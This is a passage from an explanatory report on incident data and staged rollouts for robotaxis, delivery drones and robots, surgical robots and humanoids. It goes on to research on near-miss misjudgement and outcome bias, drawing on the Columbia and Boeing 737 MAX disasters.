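Waymo responded fastest when it could restrict where or when its cars drove. New software took weeks to write, test and install. Waymo kept its service running while it developed the fix for school buses. NHTSA reported at the time that the fleet drove two million miles a week. At that rate, it drove about 16 million miles between the first known school bus incident and the date the last cars were fixed, though some cars received the fix earlier.

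The table shows when Waymo acted, but only the company's internal records could show when it first noticed each problem. The timing matters because waiting weeks to tighten restrictions after learning of an October freeway entry within hours would need a different solution from monitoring so slow that nobody recognised the entry until November. In its school-bus investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each event and requested the exact software version, video and an explanation of the car's decision (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

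Outsiders were much more likely to notice the school-bus violations than the freeway incidents, because Austin's buses carry cameras and the district had a strong reason to check the recordings. Traffic cones have no cameras, and a highway worker who saw a car drive through them might report it, but might not know whom to contact or whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

### Whether the fixes worked

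A fix can fail by leaving the original fault uncorrected, by correcting one cause but not another, or by introducing a new fault. The freeway cases look most like an incomplete fix, because cars entered closures in different ways in Phoenix and the Bay Area, then entered closures again after the software update. Waymo has not published enough about the autumn entries to show whether the original causes recurred.

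Most of the school-bus violations came after the remedy, but this is weaker evidence against Waymo than it seems, because the total could have been larger after the remedy even if the violation rate had fallen sharply. Only eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, while almost a year passed between the update and NHTSA's query, and the fleet was growing.

In Austin, Waymo's cars were committing about 1.5 violations per school week before the update was complete. Austin's total then rose from 20 on December 1 to 23 by January 23, a period of about five and a half school weeks excluding the winter holiday. At the old rate, about eight more violations would have been expected, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 4%. This rough estimate suggests that the update and other changes probably reduced violations without eliminating them.

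Waymo's school bus violations in Austin did not stop in January. The NTSB added a March 25 violation to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The roughly 20 school weeks since then are better evidence for Waymo. Even the lower winter rate would have produced about ten violations in Austin over that period. Having none would be very unlikely unless the cars had improved, the district had changed how it issued citations, or Waymo had changed where it drove.

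Citations also miss some incidents. Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation, and a car could pass a bus that had no camera. NHTSA therefore has a good reason to investigate even if Waymo's statement is accurate. In the commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman concludes that the December recall did not fully solve the problem and expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. By then Waymo may have replaced the software involved several times, though findings about how the company uses remote staff could still apply.

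### How often these events happen

The incidents alone cannot show how often Waymo's cars make these mistakes, because nobody has published how many freeway closures or stopped school buses the cars approached. The cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, which would be one error per 100 approaches if they approached 800 closures in that period, or one per 10,000 if they approached 80,000.

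Even that calculation would treat the entries as independent, which they probably were not. Of the 24 entries in the filings, 15 happened on three days. Several cars with the same software may have reached the same badly marked closure and made the same mistake. Such a cluster is strong evidence that the cars can repeat the mistake, but weaker evidence about how they handle a typical closure.

Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there were 3,000 encounters and two known violations a week, the cars would have illegally passed about one bus in 1,500. The true proportion could be higher if many violations went unrecorded, or if "encounters" included buses that were driving normally. NHTSA asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would be a better denominator.

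Raw counts also make it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passes that school year, mostly by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, but human drivers also met far more buses. On January 12, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. This weakens the case that the car was unusually reckless, but one bus stop cannot establish how often human drivers pass illegally, particularly since investigators chose it because a Waymo car had passed the bus.

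A school district could compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers by using bus cameras to count the vehicles that stop as well as those that pass. It would then have a violation rate for each group at the same bus stops.

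## Robots in homes, workplaces, streets and the air

Few robots outside Waymo's robotaxi service have both a public incident count and a public measure of exposure. Delivery drones and surgical robots come closest to having both, while humanoid robots in homes have almost no public safety record.

| Robot | How companies limit early use | Who collects incident reports | Public exposure figures |
|---|---|---|---|
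| Delivery drones | A few launch sites at a time, with federal approval | FAA and NTSB | Flights, from company statements |
| Pavement delivery robots | City pilots that limit areas, numbers or duration | Companies, some cities and residents' campaigns | Miles or deliveries, depending on the company |
| Surgical robots | Selected hospitals and approved types of operation | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Operations, from the manufacturer |
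| Factory humanoids | A few robots at each site | Workplace regulators, for severe injuries | None |
| Home humanoids | A few permitted tasks, with remote help | The manufacturer | None |

### Delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 drone carries packages of up to 5 pounds at up to 73 mph and drops them into customers' gardens from about 13 feet. In December 2024, Amazon was testing new MK30 software at its range in Oregon when a drone 217 feet up switched off all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), false readings from the drones' laser sensors caused the software to register that they had already landed. The previous model had a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes.

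Accounts differ on whether rain caused the sensor errors. According to Claims Journal, the NTSB said the update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the agency's final report found no rain in the area that day. If rain was not the cause, keeping the drones out of the rain would not have prevented the crashes.

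Testing exposed the fault before the new software reached customers. Amazon paused its commercial flights in January 2025, but said it did so mainly because dust in the Arizona desert could interfere with the altitude sensors. It resumed deliveries in April, after the FAA approved its changes.

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the agency's records, gives the timeline. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstacles. The next scan was not due until about midday, but workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49 on a route planned at about 200 feet, and the second hit it while the crane operator was looking into the first collision.

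Amazon announced the next day that it would resume flights on October 3, while both federal investigations were still open, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Particle News' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's internal review found no system faults and that the company added visual inspections for moving obstacles. The drones may well have worked as designed, but the design left up to five hours between scans, during which a crane could stand in their path. The extra inspections shorten that interval but don't eliminate it. A rule that grounds every drone on a route as soon as one disappears might also have prevented the second collision.

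### A repeated cable strike

In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden. It landed safely with damaged propellers, and Amazon itself reported the event. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

A year later, on November 20, 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery. This time the drone lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both agencies are investigating.

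The second strike shows that whatever Amazon changed after Waco did not remove the hazard. Amazon was flying far more by then, so two strikes a year apart are not evidence of a rising rate. Although the Waco strike did little damage, it was a useful warning that the same thing could happen in any garden with an overhead cable.

Amazon says it now makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day. At that rate, an event that happens once in a million flights would occur about every five and a half months. If Amazon reaches its goal of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, the same event would occur more than once a day. A single site would make too few flights to reveal it in time. *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan* (Ryan, 2026) describes sites with up to 1,000 flights a day, and at that rate a site would need nearly three years to make a million flights.

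The number of flights is also only a rough measure of exposure. The risk of hitting a cable depends mostly on the number of deliveries and on how many gardens have cables, while the risk of hitting a crane depends more on the distance flown and the amount of construction nearby.

### Pavement delivery robots

Cities usually introduce these robots through pilot programmes. Glendale, California, approved a one-year pilot in which two companies can run 30 robots each, and the city can cancel with 30 days' notice, according to Butcher, in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. Chicago's pilot began with Coco in late 2024, and a second company, Serve, joined in September 2025. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*.

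In March 2026, a Serve delivery robot and a Coco delivery robot each shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago within a few days of each other. Coco said the collision was its first with such a structure in more than a million miles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Serve told CBS News that it had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident.

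Comparing these records requires knowing how far Serve's robots travel per delivery. Suppose Serve had made 300,000 deliveries. At one mile per delivery, its rate would be 3.3 shelter collisions per million miles, about three times Coco's, but at four miles it would be 0.8, slightly lower than Coco's. Even if the distance were known, one collision each is too few to show which company has the lower rate. With one collision in a million miles, Coco's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per million miles.

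In response, Serve changed how its robots behave near bus shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. This is a sensible immediate restriction, but it depends on the robot having the shelters' locations. It may not help near a glass shopfront, so Serve also needs to find out why the robot did not detect the glass.

Chicago's delivery robots have also had a small version of the fleet-wide failures described earlier for robotaxis. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots blocked a pavement as they left their station. Coco told ABC7 Los Angeles that a deployment error had made them all reroute at once (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

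Coco and Serve send monthly reports to two city departments, according to the radio station WBEZ, and residents are petitioning the city to publish its safety data. The petition's website also serves as an unofficial incident register. It had collected more than 350 reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and about 850 later. The reports are unverified and come mostly from people who want the robots gone, but they could alert the city to hazards that the companies missed, such as a crossing where robots repeatedly block wheelchairs.

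### A pedestrian injury and an unknown operator

On September 22, 2023, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, her lawsuit alleges that the robot reversed without warning as she walked behind it and that her injuries are permanent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* adds that the robot reportedly moved towards her again while she was on the ground.

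The lawsuit alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, which leaves open whether the software or a person was in control. Only a log of who was giving the commands could resolve this, and Starship needs the answer to decide whether to correct its software, its operators' training or both.

The AI Incident Database dates the event to September 19, 2024, almost a year after it happened, which is when the news site 404 Media published the police report. Anyone who used the database to check whether a 2024 software update had made the robots more dangerous would wrongly count this injury as happening after the update.

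### Surgical robots

Surgeons control most surgical robots from a console, so these machines have much less autonomy than a robotaxi. They are a useful comparison because manufacturers have reported their failures for decades. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. The malfunction rule makes near-miss reporting mandatory, which the federal order for self-driving cars does not do.

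In 2016 Alemzadeh and colleagues published an analysis of 10,624 FDA reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, or about five malfunctions for every death or injury. Common malfunctions included electrical sparks from instruments and burnt or broken pieces falling into patients. Surgeons performed roughly 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so there was about one reported death or injury per 1,140 operations.

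That is not the rate at which robots harm patients, because some patients would have died in any operation, a report does not establish the cause, and hospitals and manufacturers miss some events. The rates were also much higher in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in gynaecology and urology, so a manufacturer's injury rate could rise because its robots moved from routine operations to harder ones, even if the robots had not changed.

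Manufacturers of surgical robots expand the range of operations and the number of hospitals in steps. Intuitive Surgical first supplied its da Vinci 5 robot to a limited group of American hospitals in 2024 before selling it more widely. Each stage is defined partly by how experienced the hospitals are, because good early results from expert teams are weak evidence of how beginners will perform.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

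American workplace records predate humanoid robots. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work from 1992 to 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the workers were doing maintenance. Sanders and colleagues searched the severe-injury reports that employers send to the federal workplace regulator and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile ones.

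These records cover only serious harm. An employer does not have to report a robot arm swinging through the space where a worker stood a second earlier. The records also omit how many hours robots worked near people, so they cannot be used to calculate an injury rate. They are a poor guide to humanoids as well, because humanoids are supposed to walk among workers and so cannot be fenced off like fixed arms.

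Few humanoids are doing regular work yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog, reports that the manufacturer Agility Robotics had commitments from nine facilities but only three robots at its main customer. If those three each worked 16 hours a day for 250 days a year, they would total 12,000 hours a year. A fault that causes one injury per 100,000 hours would cause an expected 0.12 injuries in that time, so a year without such an injury would be very likely even if the robots had the fault.

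Sales figures are not a reliable basis for calculating injury rates. One robotics founder quoted by Nexithon Technologies estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working, because most of the rest were for entertainment. Dividing injuries by installed robots could therefore make working humanoids look several times safer than they are.

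### Humanoid robots in homes

1X took more than 10,000 orders for its home humanoid, NEO, within five days of launching it in October 2025 (1X, 2026). Its California factory began full production in April 2026. The first robots went to the company's laboratory and internal home tests, and customer deliveries were planned for later in the year.

The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how 1X limits its NEO robot at first. For early owners, the robot does only basic chores by itself, and 1X blocks cooking completely. For unfamiliar tasks, owners can book a 1X employee to control the robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset. They can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter. Customers outside the United States have to wait until at least 2027.

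Starting with safer tasks makes sense, but each new skill starts a new stage of the rollout, even if the robot stays in the same house. Thousands of hours of folding laundry are little help in predicting how NEO would handle boiling water.

Total operating hours could also rise sharply when robots move from company tests to customers. Suppose 1X had tested 100 robots for 1,000 hours each without an injury. If 10,000 customers' robots then worked three hours a day, they would exceed that total in four days and reach a hundred times as many hours in about 11 months. By the earlier confidence-horizon calculation, a clean test record adds almost nothing to the confidence the company had before testing when the increase is that large.

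### What videos of malfunctions can establish

Most public evidence of humanoid malfunctions comes from short videos. In December 2025, one showed a G1 robot, made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicking an engineer whose movements it was copying. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, an entry in an automated news monitor, groups about 20 articles under this event, though several are not about the kick. An AI labelled some articles about the video as an incident because the engineer was in pain, and at least one as a hazard because that article mentioned no injury.

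The video is good evidence that a G1 can kick someone standing too close, but poor evidence of the cause. One of the articles attributes the kick to a delay in copying the engineer's movements and another to an error in measuring distance, and these need different fixes.

Another entry, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, describes a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory and narrowly missed technicians. This was a near miss in a controlled test, where developers should want to find such faults. Counts of viral videos should not influence release decisions, because they depend on which companies publish their failures.

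### Software faults in robot projects

Developers' bug reports describe less dramatic failures in much more detail. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 robot projects with public code. Pairs of researchers classified each bug by its symptom, cause and the part of the software it affected.

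The two symptoms that matter most for physical safety are conflicts or collisions, caused by 42 bugs, and unexpected movements such as a jittering arm, caused by 89. According to the paper's breakdown, 122 of these 131 bugs came from ordinary programming errors, such as giving a variable the wrong value or misusing another program's functions, and the other nine had causes specific to AI robots. Conventional code review and testing could therefore prevent many dangerous movements.

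The study cannot show how often robots fail in use. Half of the 42 collision bugs were in simulation code, where a collision hurts nobody, and the projects did not record operating hours. Liao and colleagues also kept only bugs they could reproduce or that came with clear footage showing how to reproduce them. This makes the classification more reliable, but it probably excludes many intermittent faults, which are the most likely to get through testing.

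### Trials of learned robot policies

A learned policy is the trained software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Engineers test it by repeatedly placing the objects in varied starting positions, letting the robot attempt the task and scoring the result. If the robot succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%. Even if it succeeds in all 50, its true failure rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, so a home robot that did the task 20 times a day could still fail about once a day.

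Before releasing an update, a company also needs to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes time when the difference is obvious. But if engineers keep adding trials and repeating an ordinary statistical test until it shows a difference, they will too often find one that is not real.

A sequential test avoids both problems. Here is a simple version:

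1. Run both policies from the same starting position, in random order.
2. Begin with a score of 1. If only the new policy succeeds, multiply the score by 1.5. If only the old one succeeds, multiply it by 0.5. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
3. Stop when the score reaches 20, and conclude that the new policy is better.

If the new policy is no better, the score cannot grow on average, because (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the engineers check. The test takes about 50 pairs of trials on average if the old policy succeeds 70% of the time and the new one 90%, and about 16 if the rates are 50% and 99%. In 2025 researchers from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute published a more efficient sequential test designed for robot policies.

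These trials measure task success well because success and failure are both common, but they measure rare harm poorly. It takes about 30,000 trials in which no one is hurt to show with 95% confidence that a robot hurts someone in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. At two minutes each, those trials would take 1,000 hours. If robots did hurt someone in 1 in 10,000 tasks, a fleet of 10,000 robots each doing 20 tasks a day would hurt about 20 people a day.

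A new policy can also make a robot better at its task but more dangerous. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 90% to 95% by making the robot move faster, but increases the rate of hard impacts with people from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000. The expected number of these impacts in 200 trials is 0.1, so engineers would probably see the improvement and miss the danger. They might not see any impacts if the laboratory has no children or pets. Engineers should therefore record excessive force, near-falls and dropped objects even when the robot completes the task.

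### Why the methods for cars are hard to transfer

Miles work fairly well for cars because most driving involves similar risks. A home robot might stand still for an hour, carry a baby's bottle and then climb the stairs. No single unit covers all of this, so a company would need several:

| Failure | Suitable measure of exposure |
|---|---|
| Falling over | Hours standing or walking, with stairs counted separately |
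| Dropping something | Objects lifted, by weight and type |
| Hitting a person | Hours with someone within reach |
| Remote operator's mistake | Hours under remote control |

There is no human benchmark for most of these either. Police reports and traffic surveys provide a crash rate for drivers, but nobody counts how many pans people carry across their kitchens, so the rate at which they drop them is unknown. A company could instead compare a new version of its robot with the old one, which would show whether the robot was improving but not whether it was safe enough to begin with.

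Remote operators make the figures harder still to interpret. In the press trial that SMARTmania describes, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, but a person was controlling it, so the near-fall is weak evidence of how well the software works alone. Combining data from the two kinds of operation can mislead a company more seriously. Suppose a robot drops something once every 100 hours under remote control and once every 10 hours by itself. If it works 900 hours remotely and 100 alone, it drops 19 objects. If the company then reverses those proportions, it drops 91, although the operators and the software are no worse than before. To predict that increase, the company would need a separate rate for each kind of operation.

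Homes also lack outside witnesses. School bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars in Austin, and a crane operator saw what happened in Tolleson. If a home robot almost falls on a sleeping child, its manufacturer may be the only organisation with a record of it, and will have one only if the robot recognised the event and the owner had agreed to share data.

Stopping safely is also harder for a humanoid robot than for a car. A car in trouble can usually brake and stay where it is, but a humanoid that loses power may fall over. An emergency stop that prevents a collision could still injure someone, so companies should not automatically count these stops as safe outcomes.

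### Monitoring robots after sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 20, 2027, makes some of this monitoring possible. Machines must be able to keep, for five years, a log of interventions and of safety-software versions installed after sale. If a safety system keeps learning after sale, the machine must also record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. Authorities can request these records to check that a machine complies. Manufacturers must tell authorities if a machine presents a risk, but do not have to send routine counts of near misses or operating hours.

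ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids, is being developed. If it defined loss of balance, companies could all count near-falls the same way, as California's braking threshold allows for hard stops by test cars. They would still have to publish the hours their robots spent standing and walking.

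## How people and organisations misjudge near misses

A company can record a near miss in full detail and still treat it as good news. If nobody was hurt, reviewers may conclude that the system worked, even when only luck prevented an accident. Researchers have seen people make this mistake in experiments, and accident investigators have found similar reasoning in the records of disasters.

### The lucky project manager

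Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to judge a fictional manager called Chris, who was in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Because time was short, Chris did not investigate a possible design flaw and skipped a peer review. Each participant read one of three endings:

| Ending | What happened |
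|---|---|
| Success | The spacecraft worked and sent back its data |
| Near miss | The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft send its data |
| Failure | The flaw caused the same problem, but the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost |

Participants rated Chris's decisions and leadership about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. But the near miss was much more like the failure. In both cases Chris had made the same decisions and the same flaw had appeared, and only the position of the sun was different.

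Near misses can also make people take fewer precautions. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people were less likely to buy flood insurance if they learned that earlier storms had spared their home by chance. In a second experiment, such people were also less likely to evacuate, even though all participants were given the same probability of damage.

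Some relief after a harmless outcome is reasonable, but the near miss itself can be much stronger evidence that a system is dangerous. Suppose a company thinks its system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous system has a certain kind of near miss ten times as often as a safe one, and each such event has a 20% chance of hurting someone, compared with 1% for a safe system. When the event happens, the company should lower its estimate that the system is safe from 50% to about 9%. Learning that nobody was hurt should raise that estimate only to about 11%. A reviewer who feels reassured by the incident has overlooked the evidence from the near miss itself.

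### "It almost happened" and "it did not happen"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can lead people to take more risks or fewer, depending on how they interpret it. People who think "it did not happen" see the system as resilient and take more risks, while those who think "it almost happened" see it as vulnerable and take more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

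Visible signs of harm, such as damage to a neighbour's property, encourage people to interpret a near miss more cautiously. The wording of an incident report could have a similar effect. "The car left the closed lane without contact" and "the car drove through a space where a worker had stood a minute earlier" could describe the same event.

How a near miss is interpreted also depends on the reader. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how strongly a person tends towards one interpretation or the other. Scores on the scale helped predict how people responded to a fictional near miss. A safety committee's conclusion could therefore depend partly on who its members are. In an article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, the original researchers list as an open question which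 view would prevail in a group whose members had experienced different kinds of near miss.

Evidence from a real near miss is weaker. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 survey of 871 Florida residents as the hurricane approached, and a follow-up with 255 of them months after it had missed the state. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, but most other measures of perceived flood risk did not change significantly. The small fall is consistent with the experiments, but people would naturally worry less months after a hurricane than when one was approaching, and without a comparison group the survey cannot tell this apart from complacency.

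### Outcome bias

The ratings of Chris are an example of outcome bias, judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five studies, the first with only 20 participants.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that first study with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The operation looks like a good decision on these figures, because he would live 13.8 more years on average (92% of 15) instead of 10. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed.

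People who read about a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who read about a failure, depending on whether the patient or his doctor had made the decision. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the success group would rate the decision higher than one from the failure group about 71% to 78% of the time.

The bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count, with a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. The uncertainty range for this smaller group was wide, from 0.21 to 1.08, but the result suggests that reminding reviewers to ignore the outcome won't be enough to prevent the bias.

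### What airlines learn from near misses

Airlines are a hard test of this theory because they study near misses more carefully than almost any other industry. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether US airlines became safer after near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of serious danger. Madsen warned that seemingly benign near misses might be "slipping through the cracks".

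This matches the experiments, in which visible danger made people more careful. But the near misses in the study were not randomly assigned to airlines, and some of the events that airlines ignored may have been harmless.

### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off its external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken the heat protection on the left wing, according to the investigators' summary on Spaceflight Now.

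The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had damaged the space shuttle on every flight, and that foam had come off the external tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris like this, but NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. An organisation accepts one departure from its standards, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

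The foam that destroyed Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which visual evidence exists. Six cases before Columbia's last flight are known, and NASA discovered two of them only when the Board asked it to re-examine old images.

Six harmless foam losses are very weak evidence of safety. If each loss had a 20% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would still be 0.8^6, or 26%. Even a 39% chance per loss would be compatible with the record at 95% confidence.

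The most recent warning came in October 2002, when foam from the same part dented one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. Managers decided not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to deal with it before the next launch. They ordered a study instead, then postponed its deadline until after Columbia's launch.

NASA's rules required it to show that a shuttle was safe before launching it, but in practice it used earlier safe landings to justify flying. During Columbia's last mission, engineers who wanted images of the damaged wing had to show that it was unsafe, and managers did not pursue their requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle, and the need to keep to the schedule, outweighed the engineers' concerns. NASA's safety staff, who were supposed to check those managers'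 decisions, stayed silent.

The foam stands out more in hindsight than it did at the time. NASA had waived its usual requirements for 3,233 critical items on the shuttle, and most of them never caused a disaster. Columbia is an example of how an organisation can get used to a danger, but we can't tell how often this happens from a case chosen because it ended in disaster.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

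On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia repeatedly pushed its own nose down. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software Boeing had added to adjust the aircraft's handling. The crew switched off the motor MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the crew's log entry left out the continuous stall warning and the switches they had used to regain control. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

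The first flight was a near miss, but the people who best understood the danger did not pass on the most important details. The mechanics worked on the problems listed in the log and released the aircraft.

On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for responding to this fault to the flight manual. In early December, it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the aircraft was not corrected. According to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

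The FAA took its forecast into account. The agency estimates risk both over the fleet's lifetime and before a fix is ready, and aircraft can keep flying if the interim risk is within its guidelines. The FAA relied on the new instructions while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor fault triggered MCAS, killing 157 people.

A rough calculation shows why waiting could have seemed acceptable. The forecast was for 15 crashes over the life of a fleet that would eventually reach about 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, that would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were in service during the four and a half months between the two crashes, or about 110 aircraft-years, so the forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in that time.

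But the same calculation should have raised doubts about the forecast. The fleet had completed only about 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash, so the forecast implied a chance of under 2% that a crash would happen by then. Either the first crash was very bad luck or the forecast was too optimistic. The assumption about crews was an obvious one to check. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

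The FAA also required strong evidence before it would ground the MAX. Two days after the second crash, when China and several other countries had already stopped MAX flights, it said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the fleet the next day, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

### Overreacting to a vivid event

Outcome bias can also make people change something that was working. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), by the economists Lefgren, Platt and Price, examines professional basketball, where a one-point win and a one-point loss give almost the same information about a team. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* reports that, in more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. These changes led to about one extra loss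 per team each season, according to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*.

*Replication* (2023) confirms the result for the men's professional league and finds the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. The bias has weakened over time in some cases, so coaches may be learning to correct it.

Overreaction can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that the switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. The number is uncertain because it depends on how many people would otherwise have died on the roads.

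A robotaxi company or regulator could make a similar mistake by shutting down a whole service because of one alarming video. If Waymo's own comparison of injury rates is correct, and human drivers replaced the 6 million miles its fleet drives each week, a one-week shutdown would lead to about 19 more injury crashes. This is an argument for restricting service only in the conditions where a fault occurs. If the cars drive through freeway construction zones, for example, the company could suspend freeway trips and keep the rest of the service running.

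### Designing a review around these mistakes

It is safest to decide how to respond to an event before it happens, when nobody knows how it will turn out and no launch date depends on the decision. If NASA had been unable to reclassify foam loss after each safe landing, it would have had to fix the tank or openly change its rule. Criteria set in advance also protect against overreaction to, for example, a viral video.

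The 737 MAX shows that a numerical rule can fail if its inputs are wrong. A company should therefore write down the assumptions behind its criteria and decide in advance what would make it recheck them. For example, if a company expects a fix to eliminate a fault and the fault recurs even once, it should do a new analysis as well as make another fix.

Reviewers should judge an event by how badly it could have ended. One way to reduce outcome bias is to stop the recording just before the outcome and ask reviewers to estimate the chance and severity of harm. They would see the car approaching the cones without knowing whether the lane was empty. Counting harmless outcomes is a poor substitute for these estimates. Even if Waymo's 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes had been independent, the lack of reported injuries would be consistent with a chance of injury as high as 12% per entry.

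Safety reviewers should also not be responsible for meeting the schedule. The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or launch dates, to approve any exceptions to safety requirements. Independence alone is not enough, because the FAA was formally independent of Boeing and still accepted an optimistic assumption about pilots. Reviewers also need access to the original data, enough expertise to challenge the company's analysis and the power to stop operation while a serious question is unresolved.

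The experiments tested individual judgements, so they do not show how much these procedures would improve a real safety board's decisions. A company could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same old incidents, hiding the outcomes from one group, and comparing which hazards each group chose to investigate.

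## How companies and regulators now approve expansion

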